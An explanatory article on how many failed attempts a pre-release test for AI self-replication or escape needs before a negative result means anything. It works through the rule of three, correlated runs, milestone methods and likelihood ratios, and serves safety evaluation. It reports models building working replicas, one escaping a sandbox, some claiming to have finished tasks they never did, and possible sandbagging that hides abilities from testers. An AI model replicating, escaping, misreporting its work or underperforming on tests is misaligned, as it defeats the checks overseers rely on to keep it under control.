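# How many attempts a pre-release test for AI self-replication or escape needs before a negative result can be trusted

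## What these tests look for and what counts as one attempt

Before a company releases a new AI model, its staff, and sometimes outside evaluators, test whether the model could do certain dangerous things. Two of these are self-replication and escape by an AI agent, which is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line, to work towards a goal over many steps. *Self-replication* means that an agent installs a working copy of a model, with the software that runs it, on another machine without human help. *Escape* means that an agent reaches systems outside the environment meant to contain it, such as the sealed-off test network, or sandbox, where evaluators run it.

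Both abilities add to a wider concern about loss of control, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes as AI systems operating beyond human control with no clear way to regain it. Replication would make recovery harder because defenders must disable every copy once an agent spreads on its own, as Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists loss of control among four systemic risks that developers must assess. For models up to mid-2025, they could grade only two studies of autonomous replication, and the two pointed in opposite directions.

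Developers use such a test to decide whether to release a model, and with which safeguards. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, published an example protocol in March 2024 that ties a model's score on autonomy tasks to whether the developer can safely hold the model's files, which someone may steal, and whether it should use the model in-house, deploy it, or build a stronger one. A worrying score should often lead to a pause and better tests. A reassuring score lets the developer argue that the model is safe to release because it cannot do the harm, but that argument is only as good as the testers' search for the capability. Replication now has a smaller formal role in some companies' rules. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, dropped it from a set of capability thresholds, and that OpenAI, which makes the GPT models,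 moved it to a category that does not hold up releases. The same reasoning about negative results still applies to any capability that testers look for and fail to find.

### The steps an agent must complete

A replication is a chain of fairly ordinary technical tasks. The agent gets into another machine, typically through a flaw in a program running there, and obtains credentials (login details that give it control of the machine). It copies over the model's weights (the large files of numbers that make up a trained model, about 119 gigabytes for the largest model in the experiments of Air and colleagues) and the software through which the agent works. Finally, it has to start the copy, check that it responds, and keep it running.

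Evaluators divide this chain differently. Air and colleagues at the research group Palisade use eight milestones, four for getting in and four for copying, and count a success when the replica answers requests. A replica that answers one request meets this criterion, even if it is gone an hour later. The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, a set of 20 task families, covers four abilities: obtaining the weights, getting onto new computers, obtaining the money or computing power to run there, and persistence, which means keeping access and evading human control for extended periods. It tests these abilities separately and never tests the whole chain. According to the Institute, a model that cannot do every part probably cannot replicate, but a model that can may still fail to string the parts together.

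An agent has escaped once it is past the boundary, even if it copies nothing. Air and colleagues cite an incident in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview got out of a sandbox without moving any weights. An agent can also replicate without escaping if testers give it access to a second machine, as earlier replication studies did. Testers therefore can't infer a negative result for one from a negative result for the other.

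Commercial models such as Claude and GPT run on remote servers, where the agent in the test cannot reach their weights. Air and colleagues therefore had these models install the weights of an openly available model, Qwen, instead. This tests most of the steps in self-replication but leaves out a hard one, obtaining the agent's own weights.

### Capability, propensity and refusals

*Capability* is whether a model can do something if it tries, and *propensity* is whether it tries. Evaluators measure capability by ordering the agent to replicate and watching how far it gets. They measure propensity by giving it an opportunity, and perhaps a motive, and watching whether it takes the first step unasked. The Palisade experiments measure capability, because the prompt explicitly tells the agent to break in and set up a copy.

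Refusals make it easy to confuse a model's willingness to replicate with its ability to do so. When Air and colleagues gave this task to GPT-5.4, it refused in 46 of 82 runs. Someone who read only those 46 transcripts would have seen no replication, but the model produced a working replica in 12 of the other 36 runs. Its success rate is thus 15% over all runs and 33% over the runs in which it tried. The 15% figure reflects both willingness and ability. The 33% figure is closer to measuring ability alone, although it assumes that the model would have succeeded as often in the runs it refused.

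A refusal can also depend on details unrelated to skill, so it doesn't show that a model is unable to copy itself. In the Palisade experiments, one Qwen model refused 62% of runs against the first target, none of 114 runs against the second, and 78% at the third stage. Air and colleagues attribute the 78% rate to the name of the target application, which appeared in the prompt.

In its guidelines on getting models to show what they can do, METR (2024) classes ethical refusals as "spurious" failures, which do not reflect underlying capability and which a small amount of further training would probably remove. METR recommends that evaluators fix such a failure and repeat the run, or count the run as a success. It describes these recommendations as informed guesses and had not yet tried the full procedure, so the classification is not an experimental result. The argument for it is that people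 may get around the refusals. Someone who steals the weights can train the refusals away, and so can anyone if the developer publishes the weights. Even if the weights stay secure, a widely used model faces many people trying many approaches.

A reliable refusal is a safeguard if the model stays on its developer's servers. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, argues that measuring only a model's knowledge overstates the risk if the model will not share it. Refusal rates alone understate the risk, because a model can refuse most requests and still give usable help on the few it accepts. Evaluators need to measure both knowledge and refusal rates and report them separately.

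### Prompts, runs and campaigns

A *prompt* is one wording of the task. A *run* is one complete attempt by the model; Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, calls this a "trial". A *campaign* is a series of attempts in which later ones may build on earlier ones. The *scaffold*, or harness, is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. Testing an agent means testing the model and the scaffold together, as Anthropic points out, so a failure can come from either.

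Evaluators often report *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds. If every run succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds, is lenient by design. The best model in the RepliBench tests had a pass@10 above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and a model can reach 50% by succeeding in only about 7% of its runs. This suits dangerous capabilities where one success is enough to cause harm, but pass@10 is a poor measure of how reliably a model succeeds.

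That formula holds only if the attempts are independent. Suppose that evaluators write 20 prompts, run the model 10 times on each, and see every run fail. These 200 runs are not 200 independent tests, because the ten runs on each prompt share that prompt's strengths and flaws. If the wording leaves out a fact that the agent needs, all ten runs fail for the same reason, and the last nine teach the evaluators almost nothing. The 200 runs would amount to 20 tests if the prompt completely determined the outcome, and to 200 only if the choice of prompt made no difference.

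Real cases fall in between, and Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies a standard statistical correction for them to safety tests. The correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per prompt and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how alike the outcomes on one prompt are. With ten runs per prompt and a ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so the 200 runs count as about 105 independent ones. With a ρ of 0.5, they count as about 36.

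*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows that repeated answers to the same question can't be pooled as if they were independent. Miller also found that on a reading test with many questions about each passage, a similar kind of overlap, the correct margin of error was three times the one calculated by treating every question as independent. Rewording a prompt does not necessarily create an independent attempt. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats a prompt, its paraphrases and all the answers to them as a single unit. By that standard, even the 20 prompts may count as fewer than 20 units if most of them put the same idea in different words.

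Ten runs on one prompt are less informative than runs on ten different prompts, but they are still more informative than a single run. METR found that results can vary a lot between runs with the same agent and the same prompt, even at the setting that is supposed to make a model's output least random.

Campaigns raise the same problem on a larger scale. On Kaur's account, an expert who sends a model a hundred messages, choosing each one based on the last reply, has carried out one trial. A second trial would have to start afresh, with another operator or random seed and nothing carried over. Anyone reporting "no successes in *n* attempts" therefore needs to state the *trial unit*, since *n* could otherwise be off by a factor of a hundred. The trial unit is what counts as one independent attempt, whether that is a prompt, a run or a campaign.

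### Three ways a null result can mislead

A *null result* is a test in which no attempt succeeded. Air and colleagues obtained one with GPT-5, which took full control of the target machine in 45 of the 47 runs it did not refuse but produced no working replica in any of them. The most obvious explanation is that GPT-5 lacked the capability, but a result like this has three other possible explanations, which call for different remedies.

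One possible reason for a negative result is that the model can succeed, but only rarely, and the test had too few runs to show it. If runs are independent, a model that succeeds in 1% of them has about a 62% chance of failing 47 in a row. More runs of the same kind would fix this problem. With 300 runs, the chance of seeing no successes would fall to about 5%.

A test can also come back negative because the evaluators never tried the prompt, tool or budget that works. (A budget is the amount of text, time or money that a run may use.) Finding the right combination is called *elicitation*, and it can fail for ordinary reasons. METR's examples include a bug that cuts off the task instructions, a time limit that ends the run early and a sandbox that blocks more than its designers intended. In the Palisade experiments, once the first agent had handed the copying over to a second one, the usual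 causes of failure were timeouts and a full working memory, which Air and colleagues do not regard as limits of capability. Anthropic advises engineers to suspect a broken task before an incapable agent when a leading model scores 0% over many attempts.

More runs of the same kind fix none of this, because each new run has the same fault. METR allows that even a capable team could spend a month on elicitation and still miss some simple trick. For this reason, *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, argues that a claim about a model's capability that leaves out the elicitation is only a claim about one test set-up. Kaur reaches a similar position using statistics. When the question is whether a model could produce a rare harm under *any* elicitation, a capable model is almost as likely to produce a null result as an incapable one, so a null result provides almost no evidence,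 however large *n* is.

The remaining possibility is that the model was *sandbagging*, which means performing below its ability on a test, by its own choice or because someone trained it to. In its RepliBench runs, the AI Security Institute saw behaviour that could have this effect. Some models claimed to have finished a task without taking any action, and others noticed that they were in a simulation and then refused to go on. The Institute does not claim that the models were deliberately hiding their abilities. But the possibility alone weakens a null result, because a behavioural test can show the least a model is able to do but, unless the model cooperates, not the most. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) derives this limit formally by showing that a capable model can behave exactly like one that lacks the ability, provided it can notice every distinction that its evaluator notices.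 If the model misses some of those distinctions, exhaustive questioning will reveal that it does.

Whether more runs would expose a model that holds back depends on how consistently it does so. GPT-5.4 refused in some runs and complied in others, which only lowered its overall success rate, and more runs can make up for a low rate. They can't expose a model that recognises the test and underperforms every time. Kaur argues that if a model settles on one policy when it infers that it is being tested, every run reflects that policy, so all the runs together can't reveal more than the policy allows. Evaluators can still check whether their methods would get past such a model. METR suggests trying the whole procedure on a "password-locked" model, which has been trained to hide a skill unless the prompt contains a password.

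## What a series of failed attempts proves

Sandbagging aside, if every attempt has the same chance of success, *p*, and no attempt affects another, then one attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and *n* attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. A model that succeeds in 10% of its attempts will fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time, so ten failures do little to rule out a 10% success rate.

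An evaluator who has seen *n* failures can ask how large *p* could be before such a record became too unlikely to believe. The usual cut-off is 5%. Setting the probability of *n* failures equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, and so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Any higher rate would produce an unbroken series of failures less than 5% of the time, so this value is the *upper bound* at 95% confidence. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a paper on small medical trials, derives the same formula for the side effects of a new treatment.

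When *p* is small, the bound is about 3/n, a shortcut statisticians call the *rule of three*. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so *np* is about 3. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained the rule to doctors in 1983 in "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?", but *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, traces its first discussion in medicine to 1975.

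| Attempts, all failed | Exact upper bound (95%) | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | not usable |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 47 | 6.2% | 6.4% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1.0% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 0.58% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 0.14% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.03% |

GPT-5's 47 failures in the Palisade experiments are thus compatible with any success rate up to about one in 16.

Solving the same equation for *n* gives the number of attempts needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. That number grows about tenfold with each tenfold drop in the success rate. It is 299 if the model succeeds once in 100 attempts, 2,995 if it succeeds once in 1,000, and 29,956 if it succeeds once in 10,000.

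If a model succeeds on average once in 10,000 runs, a test of 300 runs would find no successes 97% of the time, and the evaluators could truthfully report an upper bound of 1% on its success rate. If users then ran the model a million times under the same conditions, about 100 runs would succeed. The reported bound would be correct, but it would not rule out a success rate high enough to matter at that volume.

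Some surgeons made a similar mistake when keyhole surgery became popular, claiming that their operations caused no deaths or even no complications. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* that n operations without an adverse event are still consistent with a risk of up to 3/n. Drug-safety specialists also apply this rule to subgroups of patients, with n as the number of people in the subgroup. Similarly, if evaluators spread an agent's 300 failed runs evenly over ten target machines, the upper bound on the agent's success rate is 1% for the mixture but 9.5% for any one machine, which accounts for only 30 runs.

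### An upper bound is not an estimate

The exact bound is the zero-success case of the *Clopper-Pearson interval*, a method from 1934. Evaluators of language models more often report a standard error, which Miller recommends calculating from the central limit theorem. For a success rate, the standard error is √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the share of attempts that succeeded and n is the number of attempts. When every attempt fails, p̂ is zero, so the standard error is also zero. Taken literally, ten failures would prove that the model can never succeed. Miller's version for grouped questions has the same defect because it also measures how far scores spread around their average, and here all the scores are the same.

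In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) checked how well such error bars work on small tests by simulating 80,000 sets of results from models with preset success rates. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They prefer the Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval to Clopper-Pearson, which they consider wider than necessary.

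For a null result, the choice among these three methods hardly matters. After 47 failures, the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is 7.6% by Wilson, 7.5% by Clopper-Pearson and 7.4% by the Bayesian method with a uniform starting belief. Whether the interval is one-sided or two-sided matters more, since the one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound is 6.2%. Evaluators should state in their reports whether the interval is one-sided or two-sided.

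An upper bound of 6.2% at 95% confidence means that, if the true rate were higher than 6.2%, an unbroken series of failures this long would occur less than 5% of the time. People easily misread it as a 95% chance that the true rate is below 6.2%. Calculating a probability for the rate itself requires starting with some belief about it, called a *prior*, and updating that belief on the evidence.

When the data contain no successes, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) show this in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* with an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand. An older contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give patients before a scan, caused a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 people. A new one caused none in its first 167 patients. By the rule of three, the new agent's risk could be as high as 1.8%, twelve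 times that of the old one. Winkler and colleagues instead start from the belief that the new agent is about as risky as the old one, with a 95% chance that its risk is less than five times as high. After taking into account the 167 patients without a reaction, they find a 95% probability that the risk is below 0.11%.

Choosing a neutral prior doesn't solve the problem, because after ten failures the priors that statisticians commonly treat as neutral give 95% upper limits on the success rate ranging from almost zero to 24%. Winkler and colleagues conclude that analysts should use everything they know and report the whole range of resulting probabilities rather than a single cautious figure.

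That advice is harder to follow for a new AI model than for a contrast agent. The obvious counterpart to the old agent is the developer's previous model, whose success rate is probably too low a starting point because developers generally try to make each model more capable than the last. The rule of three gives a looser upper bound, but it doesn't depend on a guess about how much the new model has improved.

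### How far a null result should shift belief

A developer deciding on a release is usually comparing the possibility that the model is unsafe with the possibility that its risk is acceptable. Kaur calculates how far a null result should shift belief from the first towards the second. Her paper is a July 2026 preprint from APIsec Research Labs, the research arm of a security firm. She says its mathematics is elementary and dates back to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, and anyone can check the figures with a calculator. Her paper applies this mathematics to the design of safety tests, which is its contribution.

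Let *q₁* be the chance that one trial of the test procedure finds the behaviour in an unsafe model, and *q₀* the chance that it does so in an acceptable one. If *n* independent trials all find nothing, the *likelihood ratio* is

[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]^n.

This ratio multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and the closer it is to zero, the more reassuring the negative result.

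AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, is a fixed list of 520 prompts. Suppose that an unsafe model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000, and an acceptable model to one in 2,000. A clean result on all 520 then has a likelihood ratio of 0.77, which lowers a 50% probability that the model is unsafe to only 44%. If the two rates are instead one in 100 and one in 200, the ratio is about 0.07, and the probability falls from 50% to 7%.

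Kaur concludes from this arithmetic that a clean test of modest size is strong evidence when the harm is common, and she criticises the growing view that safety benchmarks are nearly worthless. When the harm is rare, the same test is weak evidence. If the acceptable model's rate of harm is half the unsafe one's, cutting the odds that a model is unsafe by a factor of ten requires 458 clean prompts when the unsafe rate is one in 100, 4,602 when it is one in 1,000 and 46,049 when it is one in 10,000. At one in 100,000 it requires 460,514, well beyond the 100,000 prompts she treats as a practical limit. For harms that rare, she advises developers to stop enlarging the benchmark and look for another kind of evidence.

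She also finds that, for common harms, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single harmful answer. At an unsafe rate of one in 100 and with 520 prompts, the clean result has 1.4 times the weight on a logarithmic scale. Both results point towards safety at that rate, because the unsafe model would be expected to give about five harmful answers and the acceptable one two or three.

The comparison also concerns how often a model does something, but the first question for self-replication is whether the model can do it at all. On that question, one success outweighs any number of failures. In Kaur's analysis, a reproduced success multiplies the odds that the model is capable by 1/ε, where ε is the probability that the grading procedure wrongly reports a success. If ε is 1%, the odds rise a hundredfold.

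Evaluators should choose the value of ε carefully, because a seemingly cautious upper bound on grading errors would make a lone successful replication look less important than it is. Winkler and colleagues describe a similar problem in newborn screening. The daughter of one of them was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule-of-three bound as the false-positive rate gave her a 1.8% chance of having the disorder, while using their best estimate of that rate gave 5.3%.

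### Why one campaign can outweigh thousands of prompts

The likelihood ratio depends on how well a procedure separates unsafe models from acceptable ones, and a skilled tester who adapts to the model's replies may separate them far better than a fixed list of prompts. In Kaur's example, a campaign has a *q₁* of 0.9 and a *q₀* of 0.1. If it finds nothing, the ratio is 0.1/0.9, or one ninth, and a 50% belief that the model is unsafe falls to 10%. On the fixed list with rates of one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, each clean prompt multiplies the odds by about 0.9995, so reaching one ninth takes roughly 4,400 clean prompts.

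These rates are illustrations, and Kaur doesn't claim that any existing red team (a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses) achieves them. They show why a high success rate against unsafe models is not enough. If *q₀* is raised to 0.85, five failed campaigns together are weaker evidence than the single campaign above. If both rates are 0.9, a failed campaign is no evidence at all, because the procedure succeeds equally often against safe models.

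For self-replication, *q₀* can be very low if evaluators count only working replicas, since a model without the ability will almost never produce one. *q₀* is higher if they count an earlier milestone, such as taking control of the target machine, which GPT-5 nearly always did without completing a replica.

A campaign's high *q₁* applies to the campaign as a whole, which is another reason to count it as one trial. If an evaluator runs one campaign of 100 messages, finds nothing and enters 100 into the rule of three, the upper bound is 3%. With the correct count of one, the bound is 95%. Kaur considers this miscount the most likely way for evaluators to misuse her method in their own favour.

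A single failed campaign leaves an upper bound of 95% yet cuts the odds ninefold because only the likelihood ratio takes account of how good the procedure is. The ratio assumes that the procedure catches nine unsafe models in ten, which has to be established separately.

### Testing the test on a model that can succeed

Medicine has a similar requirement. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for reviewers of medical studies, lists two questions to ask when a trial reports no side effects: how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, and how many patients they studied and for how long. The rule of three accounts only for the number of patients. If researchers never ask patients about headaches, they may report none, however many patients they study.

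To measure an AI test's thoroughness, evaluators need a *positive control*, a model they know has the capability. They run the full procedure on it and estimate *q₁* from how often the capability shows up. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build models that could serve this purpose but almost never publish the resulting rate. She argues that nobody can weigh the null result without that rate.

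In the Palisade experiments, GPT-5.4 can serve as a rough control for GPT-5. It produced a working replica in a third of the runs in which it tried. If GPT-5 had been equally able, and its runs were independent and faced the same conditions, the chance of 47 failures in a row would have been less than one in a hundred million. The null result therefore rules out the possibility that GPT-5 is as good at this task as GPT-5.4, but not that it succeeds in 1% of runs. A control much more skilled than the tested model makes the procedure look more sensitive than it is.

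The number of control trials matters too. Suppose that evaluators run five campaigns against a control and find the capability every time. This doesn't establish that *q₁* is 100%, because a procedure that works only 55% of the time would still succeed five times in a row in 5% of cases. A single failed campaign on the new model would prove it safe if *q₁* were 100%, but would only halve the odds that it is unsafe if *q₁* were 55% and *q₀* were 10%. To show with 95% confidence that a procedure works at least 90% of the time, evaluators would need 29 control campaigns, all of them successful.

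Evaluators also need a value for *q₀*, which Kaur considers the harder one to obtain because it requires a model they already know to be acceptable. If they can't measure *q₀*, they can assume a value that is probably too high. This is cautious because it gives the null result less weight than it should have.

Sandbagging weakens this approach because the control measures how often the procedure draws out a capability from a model that isn't hiding it. If the new model recognises the test and holds back, its real *q₁* is lower than the measured one, possibly zero, and the null result is correspondingly weaker evidence that the model lacks the capability.

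### Repeated runs on the same prompt

Everything so far assumes that attempts are independent. When a test runs the same prompt repeatedly, the number of attempts has to be divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, the correction introduced earlier, where *m* is the number of runs per prompt and ρ is the correlation between them.

The divisor comes from the variance of the runs' total. If each run has variance *v*, then *m* independent runs have a total variance of *mv*. A correlation of ρ between runs adds ρv for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs, so the total variance becomes mv[1 + (m − 1)ρ]. Dividing *m* by the factor in brackets gives the *effective sample size*, which is the number of independent runs that would give an equally precise average.

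With 22 prompts, ten runs on each and a ρ of 0.5, the 220 runs count as 220/5.5, or 40, independent runs. If all of them fail, the upper bound on the success rate is 7.2%, rather than the 1.4% that 220 independent runs would give. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, traces this correction to Kish's work on survey sampling and calls the mistake of counting repeats as separate evidence pseudoreplication.

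Kaur warns that the correction is only approximate for null results. It describes how much an average varies, and a null result concerns the chance of seeing no successes at all. She recommends a *beta-binomial* model, which gives each prompt its own success rate, drawn from a spread of possible rates. For null results at a ρ of 0.5, the methods give these upper bounds at 95% confidence:

| Test | Total runs | All runs independent | Effective sample size | Beta-binomial |
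|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 prompts, 10 runs each | 220 | 1.4% | 7.2% | 4.6% |
| 22 prompts, 100 runs each | 2,200 | 0.14% | 6.6% | 2.6% |
| 220 prompts, 10 runs each | 2,200 | 0.14% | 0.75% | 0.46% |

The approximation is too pessimistic here, but both methods show that an evaluator who ignores clustering will greatly overstate what a negative result proves. Both also show that adding prompts helps more than repeating the same ones. Ten times as many runs on the same prompts lowers the beta-binomial bound from 4.6% to 2.6%, while ten times as many prompts lowers it to 0.46%.

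In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) give the same advice for measuring average accuracy. They calculate that when results vary much more between questions than between repeated runs of the same question, 100 questions with four runs each give a standard error 68% smaller than ten questions with 40 runs each. Miller shows how quickly additional repeats become less useful. In his example, answering every question twice cuts the variance by a third and answering four times cuts it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds.

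There are some measurements of ρ for real agents. Mustahsan and colleagues at the search company You.com ran most of their agents 64 times on each question. The correlation ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a benchmark that requires reasoning and tool use, and from 0.50 to 0.71 on a benchmark of questions that draw on several documents. Kaur's examples use 0.1, which looks optimistic by comparison.

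The measurements may not apply directly to a replication test. They compare different questions, and 22 wordings of a single task probably differ less in difficulty than 22 separate questions do. The lowest correlation, 0.30, came from the hardest GAIA questions, which the model answered correctly only 6.6% of the time. Correlation may therefore be lower when success is rare, which is the case that matters for a null result.

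Evaluators can't estimate the correlation ρ from a null result, because when every run fails, the outcomes don't vary. They have to take ρ from another source, such as the positive control, or try several values and report how much the bound changes.

An older disclosure shows what is lost when a developer reports how many prompts produced harmful answers but not how many answers were harmful. Anthropic tested Claude 2 on 328 prompts, sampled five answers to each, and reported that four prompts had produced an answer more harmful than a standard refusal. Kaur calculates from this that between 0.33% and 3.09% of such prompts would do so. But users receive individual answers, and the rate of harmful ones among the 1,640 sampled can't be calculated from Anthropic's report. Anthropic did note that about half of the sampled answers to one of the four prompts were bad, which suggests that answers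 to the same prompt are strongly correlated.

### Prompts outside the sample

All of these calculations assume that the attempts are a random sample of the situations the evaluator wants to know about. Miller states this assumption explicitly, treating the questions in a test as random draws from a much larger, unseen population of questions. Evaluators rarely choose prompts that way. They write a few that seem likely to work, so a bound from those prompts holds only for prompts of the same kind, with the same tools, scaffold and time limits.

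The 6.2% bound for GPT-5, for example, applies only to the prompt, target and time limits used in that test. GPT-5 could succeed in half of its runs with a longer time limit, and the bound would still be correct.

Kaur proves the general point with an extreme case. Suppose a model does harm only in response to a certain group of prompts, which the test almost never samples but which make up nearly all prompts in actual use. The test can find no harm for any *n*, even though the model does harm almost every time someone uses it. Without some reason to think the test resembles actual use, a null result puts no upper limit on the rate of harm in actual use.

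Kaur also used two standard measures of text similarity to compare two sets of harmful test prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real questions people had asked chatbots. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real questions. Most of those questions came from ordinary users, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the test prompts resemble those of a determined attacker. She knows of no large public collection of real attacks that would settle this.

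Even a perfect sample of current use would go out of date. Suppose that one prompt in 100,000 contains a trick that lets an agent replicate. A random sample of 520 prompts would miss it 99.5% of the time. But a user who finds the trick can publish it, and its share of prompts then depends on how many people copy it.

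## Tasks with many steps and agents with many tries

An agent that passes each of four steps one time in ten completes all four about once in 10,000 runs. Self-replication also requires a series of steps, so evaluators who always start the agent at the first step may see only failures, mostly at that step. By the rule of three, they would need about 30,000 runs without a success to rule out a success rate of one in 10,000.

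Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind proposed a cheaper method in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. They divide the task into milestones that the agent must pass in order. For each milestone, they put the agent in a prepared state, as if it had already done everything up to that point, and run it about ten times from there. The chance of completing the task is the product of the separate rates:

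P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ given M₁) × P(M₃ given M₂) × …

In the example above, about 40 of 400 complete runs would reach the second milestone and four would reach the third, and the fourth would probably go untested. If evaluators instead start 100 runs at each milestone, they can expect about ten successes at every one. Multiplying the four success rates then gives an estimate with a standard error of about two thirds of the true rate, compared with five times the true rate for 400 complete runs. Each run has to start where the previous milestone ended, so evaluators can't do this with scores from RepliBench's separate component tasks.

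Phuong and colleagues applied the method to self-proliferation, a wider category than self-replication that includes acquiring resources and setting up infrastructure. On a four-milestone task called "Implement paper", Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten unaided runs at all four milestones. Phuong and colleagues reported an upper bound below one in 2,700 on the chance that one complete trial succeeds. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, an October 2026 preprint by Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, re-examines this null result.

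Using complete trials alone, it would take nearly 10,000 failures to get a bound that low at the same 97.5% level. The milestone method needed only forty shorter runs because it multiplies the success rates at four milestones. Ten failures at a single milestone leave open a success rate of up to 31%, and multiplying four such limits gives about one in 110. The published bound is lower still because all four rates are unlikely to be at their upper limits at once.

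The result is out of date because developers have long since replaced both models, and in 2026 GPT-5.4 produced working replicas in the Palisade experiments. The method is still relevant because today's evaluators also face multi-step tasks that no run has completed.

Evaluators often start the agent at the beginning and record how far it gets. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) does this with a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. With a budget of 10 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o in August 2024 to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The best single run in that comparison completed 22 steps. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) report results for five models on this network in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, with five runs per model and up to 100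 million tokens per run. One of the five, a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview, was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks.

Counting completed steps requires no prepared states, and it shows progress long before an agent first finishes the task. But it doesn't give the probability of finishing. An agent that averages 9.8 steps out of 32 might complete the chain once in 1,000 runs or once in a billion.

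### Counting an expert's help

For milestones that the agent never passed, Phuong and colleagues instead measured how much help it needed from a human expert. At each step, the model generated several possible next actions, and the evaluators ranked them by the probability the model assigned to each. The expert picked the highest-ranked action that would make progress.

Picking action number *i* counts as log₂(i(i + 1)) *expert bits*. The first action on the list counts as 1 bit, the second as 2.6 bits and the tenth as 6.8 bits. Each bit halves the estimated chance that the agent would have succeeded alone, so a task that took 10 bits of help gets an estimate of one in 1,024. The formula is equivalent to assuming that the first action is right with probability 1/2, the second 1/6, the third 1/12 and so on.

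*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) describes a basic fault in this count. Even when nearly every action on the list would work, the expert's choice counts as at least one bit, which at least halves the estimate. In one test, the agent only had to submit the number 1 and keep doubling it, for eight milestones in all. It succeeded in 96% of unaided runs, but the expert method gave an estimate of 0.4%, because eight first choices in a row multiply to 1/256.

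No conversion from bits to probabilities can fix this. Suppose an agent has found a bug and must then print "hello world". The extra step adds a bit to the total but leaves the difficulty almost unchanged. With enough such steps, an easy task has as many bits as a hard one, even though the agent is much more likely to complete the easy one.

Højmark and colleagues tried the method on ten tasks, with three assisted runs per task and 16 candidate actions at each step. The estimates had little relation to the measured success rates and were too low every time. On one task that the agent completed in 91% of unaided runs, the estimate was 0.2%. Expert bits therefore can't serve as an upper bound on risk, but they may still help evaluators compare two models on the same task, where the trivial steps are the same for both.

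### What a failed attempt erases

The published bound of one in 2,700 applies to a single complete trial, but a deployed agent can try many times. If the trials are independent, the pass@k formula converts the chance of success in one trial into the chance of at least one success in k trials. An agent with a one in 2,700 chance of success per trial has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 2,700 trials.

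The formula doesn't account for an agent building on its earlier attempts. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues therefore count each try at a single milestone as one attempt, and ask how likely the agent is to finish all *k* milestones within *B* attempts. That likelihood depends on how much progress the agent loses when an attempt fails.

If every failure sends the agent back to the start, it has to pass all *k* milestones in a row. An unbroken series of *k* successes can begin at B − k + 1 different points in the campaign. If the agent passes each milestone with probability *p*, each such series has probability p^k, so the risk of completion is at most

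(B − k + 1) · p^k.

If the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, it needs only *k* successes anywhere among its *B* attempts. There are C(B, k) ways to choose which attempts those are, where C(B, k) is the number of ways to pick *k* things out of *B*. The risk is then at most

C(B, k) · p^k.

Take four milestones, a success rate of one in 1,000 at each, and 100 attempts. In the first case the bound is 97 × 0.001⁴, or about 1 in 10 billion. In the second it is 3,921,225 × 0.001⁴, or about 4 in a million. The agent is equally skilled in both cases, but the second bound is about 40,000 times higher. More attempts widen the difference:

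| Attempts | Completion risk if a failure returns the agent to the start | Completion risk if the agent keeps its progress |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10 billion | 4 in a million |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1.9% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 99% |

A real replication attempt probably falls in between. An agent that has stolen a password still has it after failing to copy itself, and can try again. But if the failed attempt alerts an administrator who changes the password, the agent may have to start over. Evaluators who don't know which will happen should assume that the agent keeps its progress, since that gives the higher estimate of risk.

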